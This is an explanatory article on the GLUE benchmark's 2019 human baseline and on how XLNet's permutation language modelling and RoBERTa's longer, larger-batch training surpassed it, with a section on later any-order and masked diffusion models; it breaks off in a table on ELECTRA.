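# XLNet, RoBERTa and the GLUE human baseline in summer 2019

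## The GLUE benchmark and its human baseline

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine tests of how well computer programs understand English. Researchers at New York University (NYU), the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in April 2018, and it was the main benchmark for language systems through 2019. Each system gets a single score out of 100. In May 2019 Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman of NYU published a human baseline of 87.1, which they had obtained from briefly trained crowdworkers. Microsoft's MT-DNN was the first language model to pass it, scoring 87.6 on 6 June. XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, scored 88.4 later that month, and RoBERTa, from Facebook, scored 88.5 in July. XLNet introduced a new training method, while RoBERTa used an older one for longer and on more text. Together they raised the question of how much progress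 was coming from new methods and how much from longer training on more text.

### Nine tasks and one average

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing datasets that language researchers already considered hard. All nine have the same form. The input is a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the output is a label from a short list or, for one task, a similarity rating.

| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples | Metric |
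|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a string of words is a grammatical English sentence | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | Two correlations |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent | 364,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
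| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another, yes or no | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence with a pronoun entails the version with a name in the pronoun's place | 634 | Accuracy |

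(F1 balances missed matches against false ones. Blind guessing scores 0 on the Matthews correlation, which GLUE multiplies by 100.)

In the 2019 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman showed some of the GLUE items. In CoLA, "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is acceptable and "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" is not. An RTE item begins with a report that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The second sentence, "Christopher Reeve had an accident", does not follow. Reeve did have a riding accident, but the task is to judge only what the first sentence supports. In a WNLI item, "Joan was hungry" does follow from "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry". Grammar alone doesn't determine who "she" is. A reader has to know that people give food to the hungry, and if "was"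 became "wasn't", "she" would refer to Jane.

The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task results, and a task with two metrics counts as the mean of the two. For example, the crowdworkers had an accuracy of 80.4 and an F1 of 59.5 on QQP, so their result for that task is 69.95. Their nine results average 87.05, published as 87.1. Each task carries the same weight whatever its size, so a nine-point gain on either WNLI, which has 146 test items, or QQP, which has 391,000, raises the GLUE score by one point.

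Researchers get labels for each dataset's training set and for its development set, which they can use to check their own work. They get the test set without labels, so they upload their system's answers to the GLUE website, which scores them against private labels. The best system that Wang and colleagues tried at launch scored 70.0.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and BERT

Wang and colleagues deliberately included small tasks, one with only 634 sentence pairs, too few to learn English from, to favour systems that already had general knowledge of the language. Models gained this knowledge through pretraining, in which a model is trained on a large amount of unlabelled text before it is trained on any particular task. It is then fine-tuned, which means trained further on the labelled examples of one task. OpenAI's GPT was trained this way in 2018 and scored 72.8 on GLUE. In October of that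 year Google's BERT, from which both XLNet and RoBERTa descend, reached 80.5.

BERT is a Transformer, a neural network that represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers and updates each list at every layer with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. BERT uses the tokens on both sides for these updates, while GPT uses only those to the left. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two sizes of the model. BERT-Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about as many as GPT. BERT-Large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

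A left-to-right model can train by predicting each next word, but if every position has access to context on both sides, the model's input includes information about the word it must predict, and the task becomes trivial. Devlin and colleagues avoided this with masked language modelling, in which the training program selects 15% of the tokens at random and the model predicts them from the rest. If the program selects "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The loss, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the original token, averaged over the selected positions. Devlin and colleagues did not mask all the selected tokens because the mask symbol never occurs in fine-tuning, and they wanted to reduce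 the mismatch. The mixture made little difference to a fine-tuned model. BERT-Base scored 84.2 on MNLI's development set with the mixture and 84.3 with the mask symbol every time.

The other objective was next sentence prediction. The model receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, which it does half the time. If the first passage is about a man going to a shop, a passage about buying milk is more likely to be the real continuation than one about penguins. This objective was meant to help with tasks on pairs of sentences. When Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-Base without it, scores fell by 3.5 points on QNLI and half a point on MNLI.

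Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, put at 16GB uncompressed. Pretraining ran for 1 million steps, each updating the model on a batch of 256 text sequences, for a total of about 40 passes over the corpus. BERT-Large took four days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Devlin and colleagues tested the effect of training length with BERT-Base and found that the second half-million steps raised its MNLI score by almost a full point. The larger model also scored higher, with BERT-Large averaging 82.1 on the test sets of the eight tasks other than WNLI, compared with 79.6 for BERT-Base.

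Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. For each task, Devlin and colleagues took a fresh copy of the pretrained model, added one small layer that converts its output into a probability for each label, and trained the whole model for three passes over the labelled examples. On the small datasets, BERT-Large sometimes trained badly, depending on the random starting point, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set.

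A leaderboard score can come from an ensemble, a group of fine-tuned models whose predictions researchers combine, usually by averaging the probabilities, so that the models' errors partly cancel out. On SQuAD, a question-answering test outside GLUE, an ensemble of seven BERT-Large models reached an F1 of 91.8, compared with 90.9 for a single model. Every model in an ensemble has to run for each answer. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes large ensembles as prohibitively expensive to deploy, but leaderboard scores do not take that expense into account. BERT's GLUE score of 80.5 came from single models, one per task.

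### How Nangia and Bowman measured people

Human scores already existed for some of the nine tasks, but different groups had collected them in different ways. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, used one procedure for every task. They hired non-experts on a crowdwork platform called Hybrid. For each task, workers read a short page of instructions and then practised on 20 examples from the development set, with a button that revealed the correct answers. The instructions used everyday terms. For CoLA, for example, workers judged whether the speaker of a sentence was a native speaker of English. Workers had to get at least 65% of the practice examples right to continue, but this was a weak filter because the platform could not stop them from changing an answer after seeing the correct one.

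For the measurement, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random items from each test set (145 for WNLI) and had five different workers label each item. They used the majority answer, except for STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings. About 2% of MNLI items ended in a tie, which they broke in favour of the label more common in the development set. GLUE's organisers then scored the answers privately.

The workers also had hints about the label balance. NYU's *WNLI FAQ* said that incorrect pairs outnumbered correct ones and advised workers whose answers were evenly split to reconsider them. NYU's *RTE FAQ* said that the RTE labels were evenly split. A system trained on WNLI did not get this kind of hint, because the training set is balanced while about 65% of the test items are negative.

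Nangia and Bowman called the resulting 87.1 conservative, meaning that better-prepared people would score higher. The direct evidence comes from CoLA, where the crowdworkers scored 66.4 but five linguistics PhD students had reached 71.3 by majority vote in an earlier study by the dataset's creators. The other argument is that the workers had little guidance, most clearly on QQP. BERT could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 labelled question pairs, while the workers had only 20 pairs and a set of instructions. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write those instructions because they could find no simple rule that fitted the labels. In their samples, a narrower question sometimes counts as equivalent to a broader one and sometimes does not. "How do you prepare for a job interview?" counts as equivalent to the same question about a *first* job interview, but a question about which European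 countries offer Indians mostly free university education does not count as equivalent to one about which countries offer Indian students free education.

One of the simplest baselines in Wang and colleagues' launch paper, a network with a GLUE score of 63.9, had already scored higher on QQP than the crowdworkers did, in both accuracy and F1. This is unlikely to mean that the network understood questions better than people do. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 examples per task, its GLUE score dropped from 80.5 to 70.7, and it fell below the crowdworkers on both QQP and MRPC.

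They also looked separately at the items on which all five workers had agreed. Workers would tend to split where the instructions were unclear, so dropping the split items should remove much of that problem. It would also remove items that are simply difficult, so they had BERT scored on the same subset. Difficult items should hurt BERT as well, whereas unclear instructions could hurt only the workers. On the unanimous items, the workers scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5. The gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, and the workers moved from behind BERT to ahead of it on MRPC and QNLI. They stayed behind on QQP, where even their unanimous answers differed from the official label about one time in ten.

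The 93.7 is not a replacement for 87.1, though, because it leaves out the items on which people disagreed. Those are the items they were most likely to get wrong, so excluding them raises the human score to some degree. Majority voting also makes the baseline less conservative, since a typical worker answering alone would probably have scored lower than the group of five. With only 500 items, a task accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The baseline is best taken as what a small panel of lightly briefed non-experts can do, with a point or so of uncertainty on most tasks.

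### The position in May 2019

The human score of 87.1 was circulating before Nangia and Bowman's paper came out. It already appears on the GLUE leaderboard of 1 April 2019, which Liu and colleagues at Microsoft reproduced. An earlier draft of Nangia and Bowman's paper gave the best system's score as 82.9. By the version of 24 May, the best score was 83.9, which reduced the human lead from 4.2 points to 3.2.

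That best system was an entry called BigBird, a version of Microsoft's MT-DNN. According to *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), MT-DNN starts from BERT-Large, is trained further on all the GLUE tasks together, and is then fine-tuned on each. The small tasks gain most from this. RTE, for example, has only 2,500 training examples, but it can benefit from the 393,000 in MNLI, which is nearly the same task.

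| Task | People | BERT-Large | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** |

People were ahead on six of the nine tasks, mostly by a few points, but on WNLI the gap was 30.8. The 65.1 in both columns is the score for answering "does not follow" every time. Devlin and colleagues had submitted those answers because no trained system had done better. They called the dataset problematic, and it does have a flaw. Some sentences occur in both the training and the development set with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training examples gets the matching development examples wrong. Nangia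 and Bowman answered that people scored 95.9 on the test items, one of their best results on any task, and that the problem was models that could not learn from 634 examples without statistical cues.

In May 2019, models were still below the human score of 87.1 only because of WNLI, a test of 146 sentence pairs that counts as much as any other GLUE task. Over the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and humans 85.9. These scores are level for practical purposes, especially since BigBird's QNLI result comes from a revised test set on which BERT-Large scored 1.6 points higher than on the original.

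## June 2019: XLNet and permutation language modelling

MT-DNN raised BERT's GLUE score by adding a stage of training after pretraining. In *XLNet* (2019), Yang, Dai and colleagues changed the pretraining itself. Their model, released on 19 June 2019, is about the size of BERT-Large. Like GPT, it predicts words one at a time, but in random order, so over many sequences it learns to use the context on both sides of a word.

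### Two faults in BERT's objective

BERT predicts each masked word separately. If the training program masks two words in a sentence, the model's prediction for one of them cannot take the other into account. Write *N* for the tokens that stay visible and *T* for the tokens the model has to predict. BERT's training then maximises

$$\sum_{x \in T} \log p(x \mid N)$$

This sum is the log-probability of all the hidden tokens together only if they are independent of each other once the visible ones are known, which is rarely true of language. An autoregressive model does not need that assumption. It puts the tokens in some order and predicts each from those before it, so for the same hidden tokens XLNet's training maximises

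$$\sum_{x \in T} \log p(x \mid N \cup T_{<x})$$

where $T_{<x}$ stands for the hidden tokens that come before *x* in the order.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "New York is a city". Both models have to predict "New" and "York", and XLNet has drawn the order "is", "a", "city", "New", "York". With *C* for the three visible words, the two objectives are

$$\text{BERT:}\quad \log p(\text{New} \mid C) + \log p(\text{York} \mid C)$$

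$$\text{XLNet:}\quad \log p(\text{New} \mid C) + \log p(\text{York} \mid C, \text{New})$$

The terms for "New" are identical. The terms for "York" differ because only XLNet can use "New" to predict "York". Suppose New York and Los Angeles were the only names that fitted, and were equally likely. The best BERT could do is split its first prediction evenly between "New" and "Los" and its second between "York" and "Angeles". That gives New York a probability of one quarter, the same as "New Angeles". XLNet could give "New" a probability of one half and "York" a probability of one after "New", so New York would have a probability of one half.

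The example makes the fault look worse than it is. BERT masks words at random, so when "York" is masked, "New" is still visible about 85% of the time, and BERT can learn the connection from those cases. XLNet learns such connections from more of its predictions, so its advantage is more in how much it learns from each sequence than in what it can eventually learn.

The other fault is the mismatch between pretraining with mask symbols and fine-tuning without them. Devlin and colleagues had tried to reduce it by leaving some of the selected words in place, but Yang and colleagues point out that this cannot remove the mismatch, because the task becomes trivial if it is done often. XLNet avoids the problem because its input contains no masks. This may not matter much for GLUE, though, since BERT-Base had done no worse on MNLI when the mask symbol replaced every selected word.

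### Changing the order of prediction

A left-to-right model like GPT has neither fault, but it can learn to predict "York" only from "New", not the reverse. Yang and colleagues give the example of finding the answer to "Who is the singer of Radiohead?" in the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead". In a left-to-right model, the representation of "Thom Yorke" contains nothing about Radiohead, which comes later, so a standard answer-selection layer has little basis for picking it.

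Permutation language modelling relies on the fact that the product rule of probability works in any order. A sequence of four tokens has 24 possible orders, and one of *n* tokens has *n*!. For each training sequence the program draws one order at random, and the model predicts each token from those that precede it in that order. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_{<t}})\right]$$

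where *z* is the random order, $z_t$ is the position that comes *t*-th in it, and the expectation is an average over all orders. With the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the model predicts the third token with no other token of the sequence to go on, the second from the third, the fourth from those two, and the first from all three. In a different order the third token might come last, with both its neighbours available. The model uses the same parameters for every order, so it has to learn to draw on words from either side.

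Each token keeps the encoding of its real position in the sentence. The permuted order only restricts attention, so that a token cannot attend to tokens that come later in that order. Shuffling the words themselves would have prepared the model poorly for fine-tuning, where the text is always in its normal order.

### Two-stream attention

An ordinary Transformer can't predict tokens in an arbitrary order, because its representation of the tokens so far doesn't identify which position comes next. Left-to-right models don't need this information because the next position is always the one on the right. But a permutation model could predict the words of "New York is a city" in the order "is", "a", "city", "New", "York" or the order "is", "a", "city", "York", "New". After "city" the context is the same in both, so an ordinary Transformer would make the same prediction for the sentence's first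 position as for its second, although the answers are "New" and "York". BERT avoids the problem because its mask symbol carries the encoding of the position to be predicted.

The natural remedy is to predict from a representation at the target position, but that representation would have to meet two conflicting requirements. When the model predicts "York", the representation must include the position but not the word, or the model could copy the answer. When the model predicts later tokens, the representation must also include the word, because "York" is now part of their context.

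XLNet therefore computes two representations for a position:

- The *content* representation starts as the embedding of the word, the list of numbers that stands for it. At each layer it draws on itself and on the content of tokens earlier in the order.
- The *query* representation starts as a learned vector that is the same at every position. At each layer it draws on the content of earlier tokens only, so it depends on its own position but not on the word there.

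The model makes its prediction from the query representation in the last layer. In the example, the query representation at the second position combines the content of "is", "a", "city" and "New", while the content representation there includes "York" and is available to tokens later in the permutation order. The two streams share their weights, so the second stream adds computation but almost no parameters. After pretraining, researchers drop the query stream and fine-tune the content stream like any other Transformer.

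### Predicting one token in six

Training the model to predict every token in a random order was slow in preliminary experiments. The first tokens in an order have almost no context, so they are nearly impossible to predict. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model predict only about the last sixth of each order, where the context is longest. Their released training command sets 85 predictions for a sequence of 512 tokens. The other 427 tokens serve as context and need no query representation, which saves time and memory. The program also selects targets in runs of one to five neighbouring tokens.

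In practice, XLNet's pretraining is closer to BERT's than the formula with *n*! orders suggests. BERT predicts 15% of the tokens from the rest and XLNet predicts 17%. The remaining difference is that XLNet can use earlier targets when predicting later ones.

### What came from Transformer-XL

XLNet has the same number of layers as BERT-Large and the same layer width, but differs in both training objective and architecture. Yang and colleagues built XLNet on Transformer-XL, a left-to-right language model designed for long texts, and took two techniques from it.

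XLNet takes relative position encoding from Transformer-XL, where attention depends on how far apart two tokens are. BERT instead gives each token a code for its absolute position in the sequence. Yang and colleagues extended the relative approach to inputs with two passages. XLNet encodes only whether two tokens belong to the same passage, whereas BERT labels each token as belonging to the first or second.

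XLNet also takes recurrence from Transformer-XL, which stores its representations of one stretch of text and lets the next stretch attend to them. BERT, by contrast, processes each sequence on its own. XLNet-Large keeps a memory of 384 tokens. Random orders do not interfere with this memory, because the stored representations are tied to real positions and the model can reuse them without a record of the order that produced them. The memory only works if text arrives in sequence, so Yang and colleagues fed half of each batch forwards and half backwards.

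### How much the method helped

Because XLNet changed so many things at once, the useful evidence is an ablation in which Yang and colleagues pretrained 12-layer models on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT. The middle model in the comparison has the Transformer-XL architecture but BERT's masked objective. SQuAD 2.0 is a version of the question-answering test that includes questions with no answer, and RACE consists of questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils.

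| Model | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 76.3 | 64.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Transformer-XL with BERT's objective | 79.6 | 65.0 | 84.9 | 92.6 |
| XLNet-Base, predicting 1 token in 7 | 81.3 | 66.1 | 85.8 | 92.7 |
| XLNet-Base, predicting 1 token in 6 | 81.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| The same, without memory | 80.2 | 65.6 | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| The same, with next sentence prediction | 79.8 | 66.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |

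(Scores are medians of five runs, except BERT's on RACE, which comes from another group. The last two rows modify the one-in-six model.)

On SQuAD 2.0, whose passages are long, XLNet's architecture accounts for about two thirds of its five-point gain over BERT. On MNLI, a GLUE task with short inputs, replacing the masked objective with XLNet's accounts for about one point of the one-and-a-half-point gain. The models' scores differ little on SST-2. The change of objective also involves more than permutation. On SQuAD 2.0, choosing targets in runs of consecutive tokens raises F1 by 0.4 points and adding next sentence prediction lowers it by 1.2, so secondary choices can affect the score nearly as much as the 1.8-point difference between XLNet and the model that combines its architecture with the masked objective.

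In the published NeurIPS reviews of *XLNet* (2019), one reviewer asked for a comparison on the same data with a newer BERT that masks whole words instead of pieces of them. Yang and colleagues replied with results from 24-layer models pretrained only on books and Wikipedia. They compared XLNet-Large with the best of three BERT-Large variants on each task: the original, one with whole-word masking, and one without next sentence prediction. XLNet-Large scored higher on every task they tested, including SQuAD 2.0 (87.8 against 85.5) and RACE (77.4 against 75.1). Its average lead on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI was 1.7 points. More than half of that lead came from RTE, where it scored 81.2 against 74.0. On the other seven tasks the lead averaged 0.9 points, with 88.4 against 87.3 on MNLI.

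This comparison is good evidence that XLNet's recipe beat BERT's on equal data, and using the best of three BERTs made the test fairly strict. The XLNet-Large of June, which had trained on roughly ten times as much text, led the original BERT-Large by 3.2 points on MNLI's development set. With equal data and the best of the three BERTs, the lead falls to about 1.1 points, so most of the original gap had other causes. But the comparison does not include a 24-layer Transformer-XL with a masked objective, so it cannot separate the effect of permutation from that of architecture at the size that competed on GLUE. XLNet also used more computation per training step because of its second stream and memory.

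The same reviewer wondered why a random order should work better than the sequential order in which people speak and write. Yang and colleagues answered that, over many random orders, the model learns to predict "New" from "York" as well as "York" from "New". This explains an advantage over GPT but not over BERT, which also uses context from both sides.

Another reviewer had asked how the new method changed the model's attention. Yang and colleagues found three attention patterns in XLNet that were absent from BERT, such as attending to every token except the current one. All three involved relative positions, so they probably came from the parts of the design taken from Transformer-XL. Yang and colleagues conjectured that these patterns contributed to XLNet's better results, and that permutation mostly helped the model learn more from the same data.

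### Any-order prediction and masked diffusion

XLNet did not last as a model for tasks like GLUE. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as expensive to train and largely superseded by models that improved on BERT's masked objective. Its way of predicting words has returned in masked diffusion language models, which generate text. In training, these models learn to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, is hidden. To write, they start with only mask symbols and fill in some of them at each step. The largest one listed in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) is LLaDA2.0, with 100 billion parameters.

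Masked diffusion looks like an extension of BERT, but its loss is the same as that of permutation language modelling over whole sequences. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, set out the equality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_{z_i} \mid x_{z_{<i}})\right] = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right] dt$$

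The left side is the any-order loss and the right side is the diffusion loss, where *t* is the share of tokens hidden. At any point in a random order, the tokens already predicted are a random subset of the sequence, and the next one is a random pick from the rest. Averaging over orders is therefore the same as hiding a random number of tokens and predicting a hidden one from those still visible. A higher masking rate means more predictions, so the factor 1/*t* gives every rate equal weight.

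The equality limits where Yang and colleagues' objection to independent predictions applies. Predicting hidden words separately is a problem when a diffusion model fills several positions in one step, because it can mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". It is not a flaw in a training loss that covers every masking rate, since some training examples hide only "York" and others hide "New" as well.

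XLNet covered only a small part of this range, since it always had about five sixths of the text as context. Guo and Ermon (2025), in *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding*, measured the effect by having the 110-million-parameter XLNet of 2019 fill gaps in five-sentence stories. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the original. With one sentence missing, XLNet scored 14.4, slightly above the best of three diffusion models of similar size. With three missing, it scored 7.7, while the same diffusion model scored 16.4. After further training on a wider range of gaps, XLNet's score rose to 18.0 with three sentences missing but fell to 13.1 with one missing.

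Two-stream attention has returned because it can make generation faster. A left-to-right model can store its computations for earlier tokens and reuse them at each step. Most diffusion models can't, because they use attention in both directions, so each newly filled position changes the representations of the others. An any-order autoregressive model can reuse stored computations, but it needs a way to identify the position it is filling. XLNet's query stream solved this problem. In *Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) added two-stream attention to Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and gradually moved them from left-to-right to random orders. The largest model correctly answered 19.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 18.5% for the better of two 7-billion-parameter diffusion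 models.

The Llama model it started from had scored 52.1%. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to training on only 2 billion tokens, and the score rose from 16.2% to 22.5% as they went from 1.5 to 2.5 billion. But their model began with Llama's weights, so the conversion lost much of an ability Llama already had.

The second stream may do more than separate position from word. In *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention*, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) built a single-stream model that receives the target position without the word. It matched a diffusion model on sequences of 128 characters but fell clearly behind at 1,024. They propose that a single stream has to use the same attention for two tasks. To predict a word, it should attend to the word's neighbours in the sentence, and to summarise the text so far, it should attend to the tokens it processed most recently. These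 are the same tokens in left-to-right text, but usually not in a long random order. This remains a hypothesis, since their models had only 8 million parameters and they did not test a two-stream model for comparison.

Results from Xue and colleagues also give some support to the NeurIPS reviewer's doubt about random order. They trained two models with the same architecture, one left to right and one in random orders. The random-order model learned much more slowly at first, as Yang and colleagues had found in 2019. Even a single scrambled order, kept fixed throughout training, was slower to learn than left to right. When they used the normal order for 10% of the training examples, the model improved at prediction both left to right and in random orders.

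## July 2019: RoBERTa and the case for more training

XLNet had trained on more text than BERT and for longer, so its GLUE score didn't isolate the contribution of its new objective. Liu and colleagues, at Facebook and the University of Washington, instead kept BERT's architecture and masked language modelling and changed the rest of its training. They tested most of the changes on 12-layer models, which take less compute to train, and then combined them in a 24-layer model the size of BERT-Large.

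### Changes to the recipe

The 12-layer models in this table all trained on BERT's books and Wikipedia text, for 1 million steps with batches of 256 sequences.

| 12-layer model | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Liu and colleagues' reimplementation | 78.3 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| With fresh masks on every pass | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Also without next sentence prediction | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 |

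(Scores are medians of five runs on the development sets.)

**Full-length inputs.** BERT had trained on shortened sequences for the first 90% of its updates, while the reimplementation used sequences of up to 512 tokens throughout. This change may explain the two-point gain on SQuAD 2.0, where the passages are long, but Liu and colleagues did not test it separately and also retuned the optimiser. In a related test, shorter inputs lowered scores. Replacing pairs of longer passages with pairs of single sentences reduced SQuAD 2.0 from 78.7 to 76.2 and MNLI from 84.0 to 82.9.

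Before training began, BERT's program made ten copies of the text with different masks, so over 40 passes the model trained on each masked version four times. RoBERTa's program drew new masks every time a sequence came up. The change made little difference at BERT's training length, but a longer run with BERT's method would have repeated each masked version many more times.

Liu and colleagues removed the next sentence prediction objective and filled each input with consecutive sentences, instead of two passages that often came from different documents. Together, these changes raised the MNLI score by 0.7 points, whereas Devlin and colleagues had found that removing the objective hurt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier test may have removed the objective but kept the two-passage format. No run changed only one of the two, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

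Each update moves the model's parameters in a direction averaged over a batch of training examples. A larger batch makes that direction less noisy, so the step can be larger. With the same number of passes over the text, accuracy on MNLI was 84.7% with batches of 256, 85.2% with 2,000 and 84.6% with 8,000. Perplexity on held-out text, the exponential of the average loss, was 3.99, 3.68 and 3.77 respectively. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Batches of 2,000 did best on both measures, but Liu and colleagues chose 8,000 because larger batches are easier to spread over many machines.

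RoBERTa has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, compared with BERT's 30,000. It builds them from bytes, so it can encode any text without a symbol for unknown characters. This encoding did slightly worse on some tasks in early experiments, but Liu and colleagues adopted it for its generality.

None of this makes much difference on MNLI. With BERT's text and number of passes, the 12-layer model trained with large batches scored between 84.6 and 85.2, compared with 84.3 for BERT-Base. When Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on ten times the text and 16 times as many sequences, it reached 87.6, a point above BERT-Large, which has almost three times as many parameters.

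### More text and longer training

Liu and colleagues increased the amount of text and training for the 24-layer model in stages. Multiplying batch size by steps gives the number of sequences each model processed.

| Model | Text | Batch size × steps | Sequences (billions) | MNLI | Mean of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16GB | 256 × 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa | 16GB | 8,192 × 100,000 | 0.82 | 89.0 | 87.8 |
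| RoBERTa | 160GB | 8,192 × 100,000 | 0.82 | 89.3 | 87.9 |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 8,192 × 300,000 | 2.5 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 8,192 × 500,000 | 4.1 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| XLNet, June 2019 | 126GB | 2,048 × 500,000 | 1.0 | 89.8 | 87.4 |

(Development-set scores of single models. The mean covers the GLUE tasks other than WNLI.)

RoBERTa gained 3.6 points over BERT-Large on MNLI, and 2.4 of them came with the 16GB run. Liu and colleagues credit those 2.4 points to their design choices, since that run used the same text as BERT. But it processed 3.2 times as many sequences, and the gap in tokens was wider because many of BERT's sequences were short. The design choices were worth less than a point on MNLI in the 12-layer tests, so much of the 2.4-point gain was probably due to extra training. The 16GB run also had a higher mean score across eight tasks than the June version of XLNet, which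 was trained on eight times as much text and slightly more sequences.

Training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps added 0.3 points on MNLI but almost nothing to the mean, because RTE and CoLA scores fell. The new text consisted of 63 million news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a collection of stories. It made the training data both larger and more diverse, and Liu and colleagues say they did not separate the two effects. They also never trained on the original 16GB for 500,000 steps, so it is unknown how much of the gain from longer training depended on the new text. The last 200,000 steps still added 0.2 points on MNLI, and Liu and colleagues expected further training to help.

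### XLNet's second run

In the June 2019 version of *XLNet*, by contrast, Yang and colleagues reported that their model still underfitted its training text after 500,000 steps, but that training it further did not help on downstream tasks. They concluded that a model of that size lacked the capacity to make full use of so much text. A month later RoBERTa, at about the same size, was still improving after training on four times as many sequences. Liu and colleagues noted that XLNet might also improve with more tuning.

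For the January 2020 version of the XLNet paper, Yang and colleagues reused RoBERTa's training settings, including the batch size of 8,192, but kept XLNet's own training text. XLNet's MNLI score rose from 89.8 in the June version to 90.8, ahead of RoBERTa's 90.2. Its score rose from 88.8 to 90.6 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 81.7 to 85.4 on RACE, compared with RoBERTa's 83.2 on RACE. The January version still describes the model as underfitting but no longer attributes this to its capacity.

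The two tests may have produced different results because they were set up differently. In June, Yang and colleagues extended a run whose learning rate, the size of each update, had already declined on schedule. A finished run that has stopped improving is weak evidence about what a bigger run would do. In January, they trained with larger batches from the start.

The January results are also the best comparison of the two methods at full scale. Both models processed 4.1 billion sequences, though of different text, and XLNet needed more computation per sequence. XLNet led by 0.6 points on MNLI and by only 0.2 on the eight-task mean. Its MNLI lead over the best BERT on equal data had been 1.1 points. XLNet's method still helped, especially on RACE's long passages, but it helped far less on GLUE than the June comparison with BERT had implied.

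### Results at unequal budgets

All this training required hardware that few groups had. BERT-Large had trained on 64 TPU chips for four days. The June version of XLNet trained on 512 newer TPU v3 chips for two and a half days, and the January version used the same number for five and a half. RoBERTa's run of 100,000 steps used 1,024 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about a day, which implies around five days for the full 500,000 steps.

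In June 2019, shortly after XLNet's release, the language researcher Anna Rogers argued in a blog post that a top score achieved with more data and compute is not research news. *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019) recounts her main complaint, that leaderboards rank models by score alone, regardless of the data, compute or training time used. RoBERTa supports her complaint about comparison, since an old method with a larger training budget matched the new one. Her claim about news fits less well, because RoBERTa showed that BERT had stopped far short of what its design could do, and this finding changed how people read the results of every model published since BERT. But establishing it took a larger training budget than XLNet's, and a small laboratory could not have checked it.

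### Later tests of the case for scale

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) addressed Rogers's complaint in *ELECTRA* by counting the arithmetic operations that each model's pretraining required. ELECTRA has a different objective, in which a small network replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives and the main model judges whether each token is the original. Clark and colleagues also trained their own BERT-Large with the same text and compute as ELECTRA's shorter run.

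| Model | Pretraining operations | Mean of eight GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|
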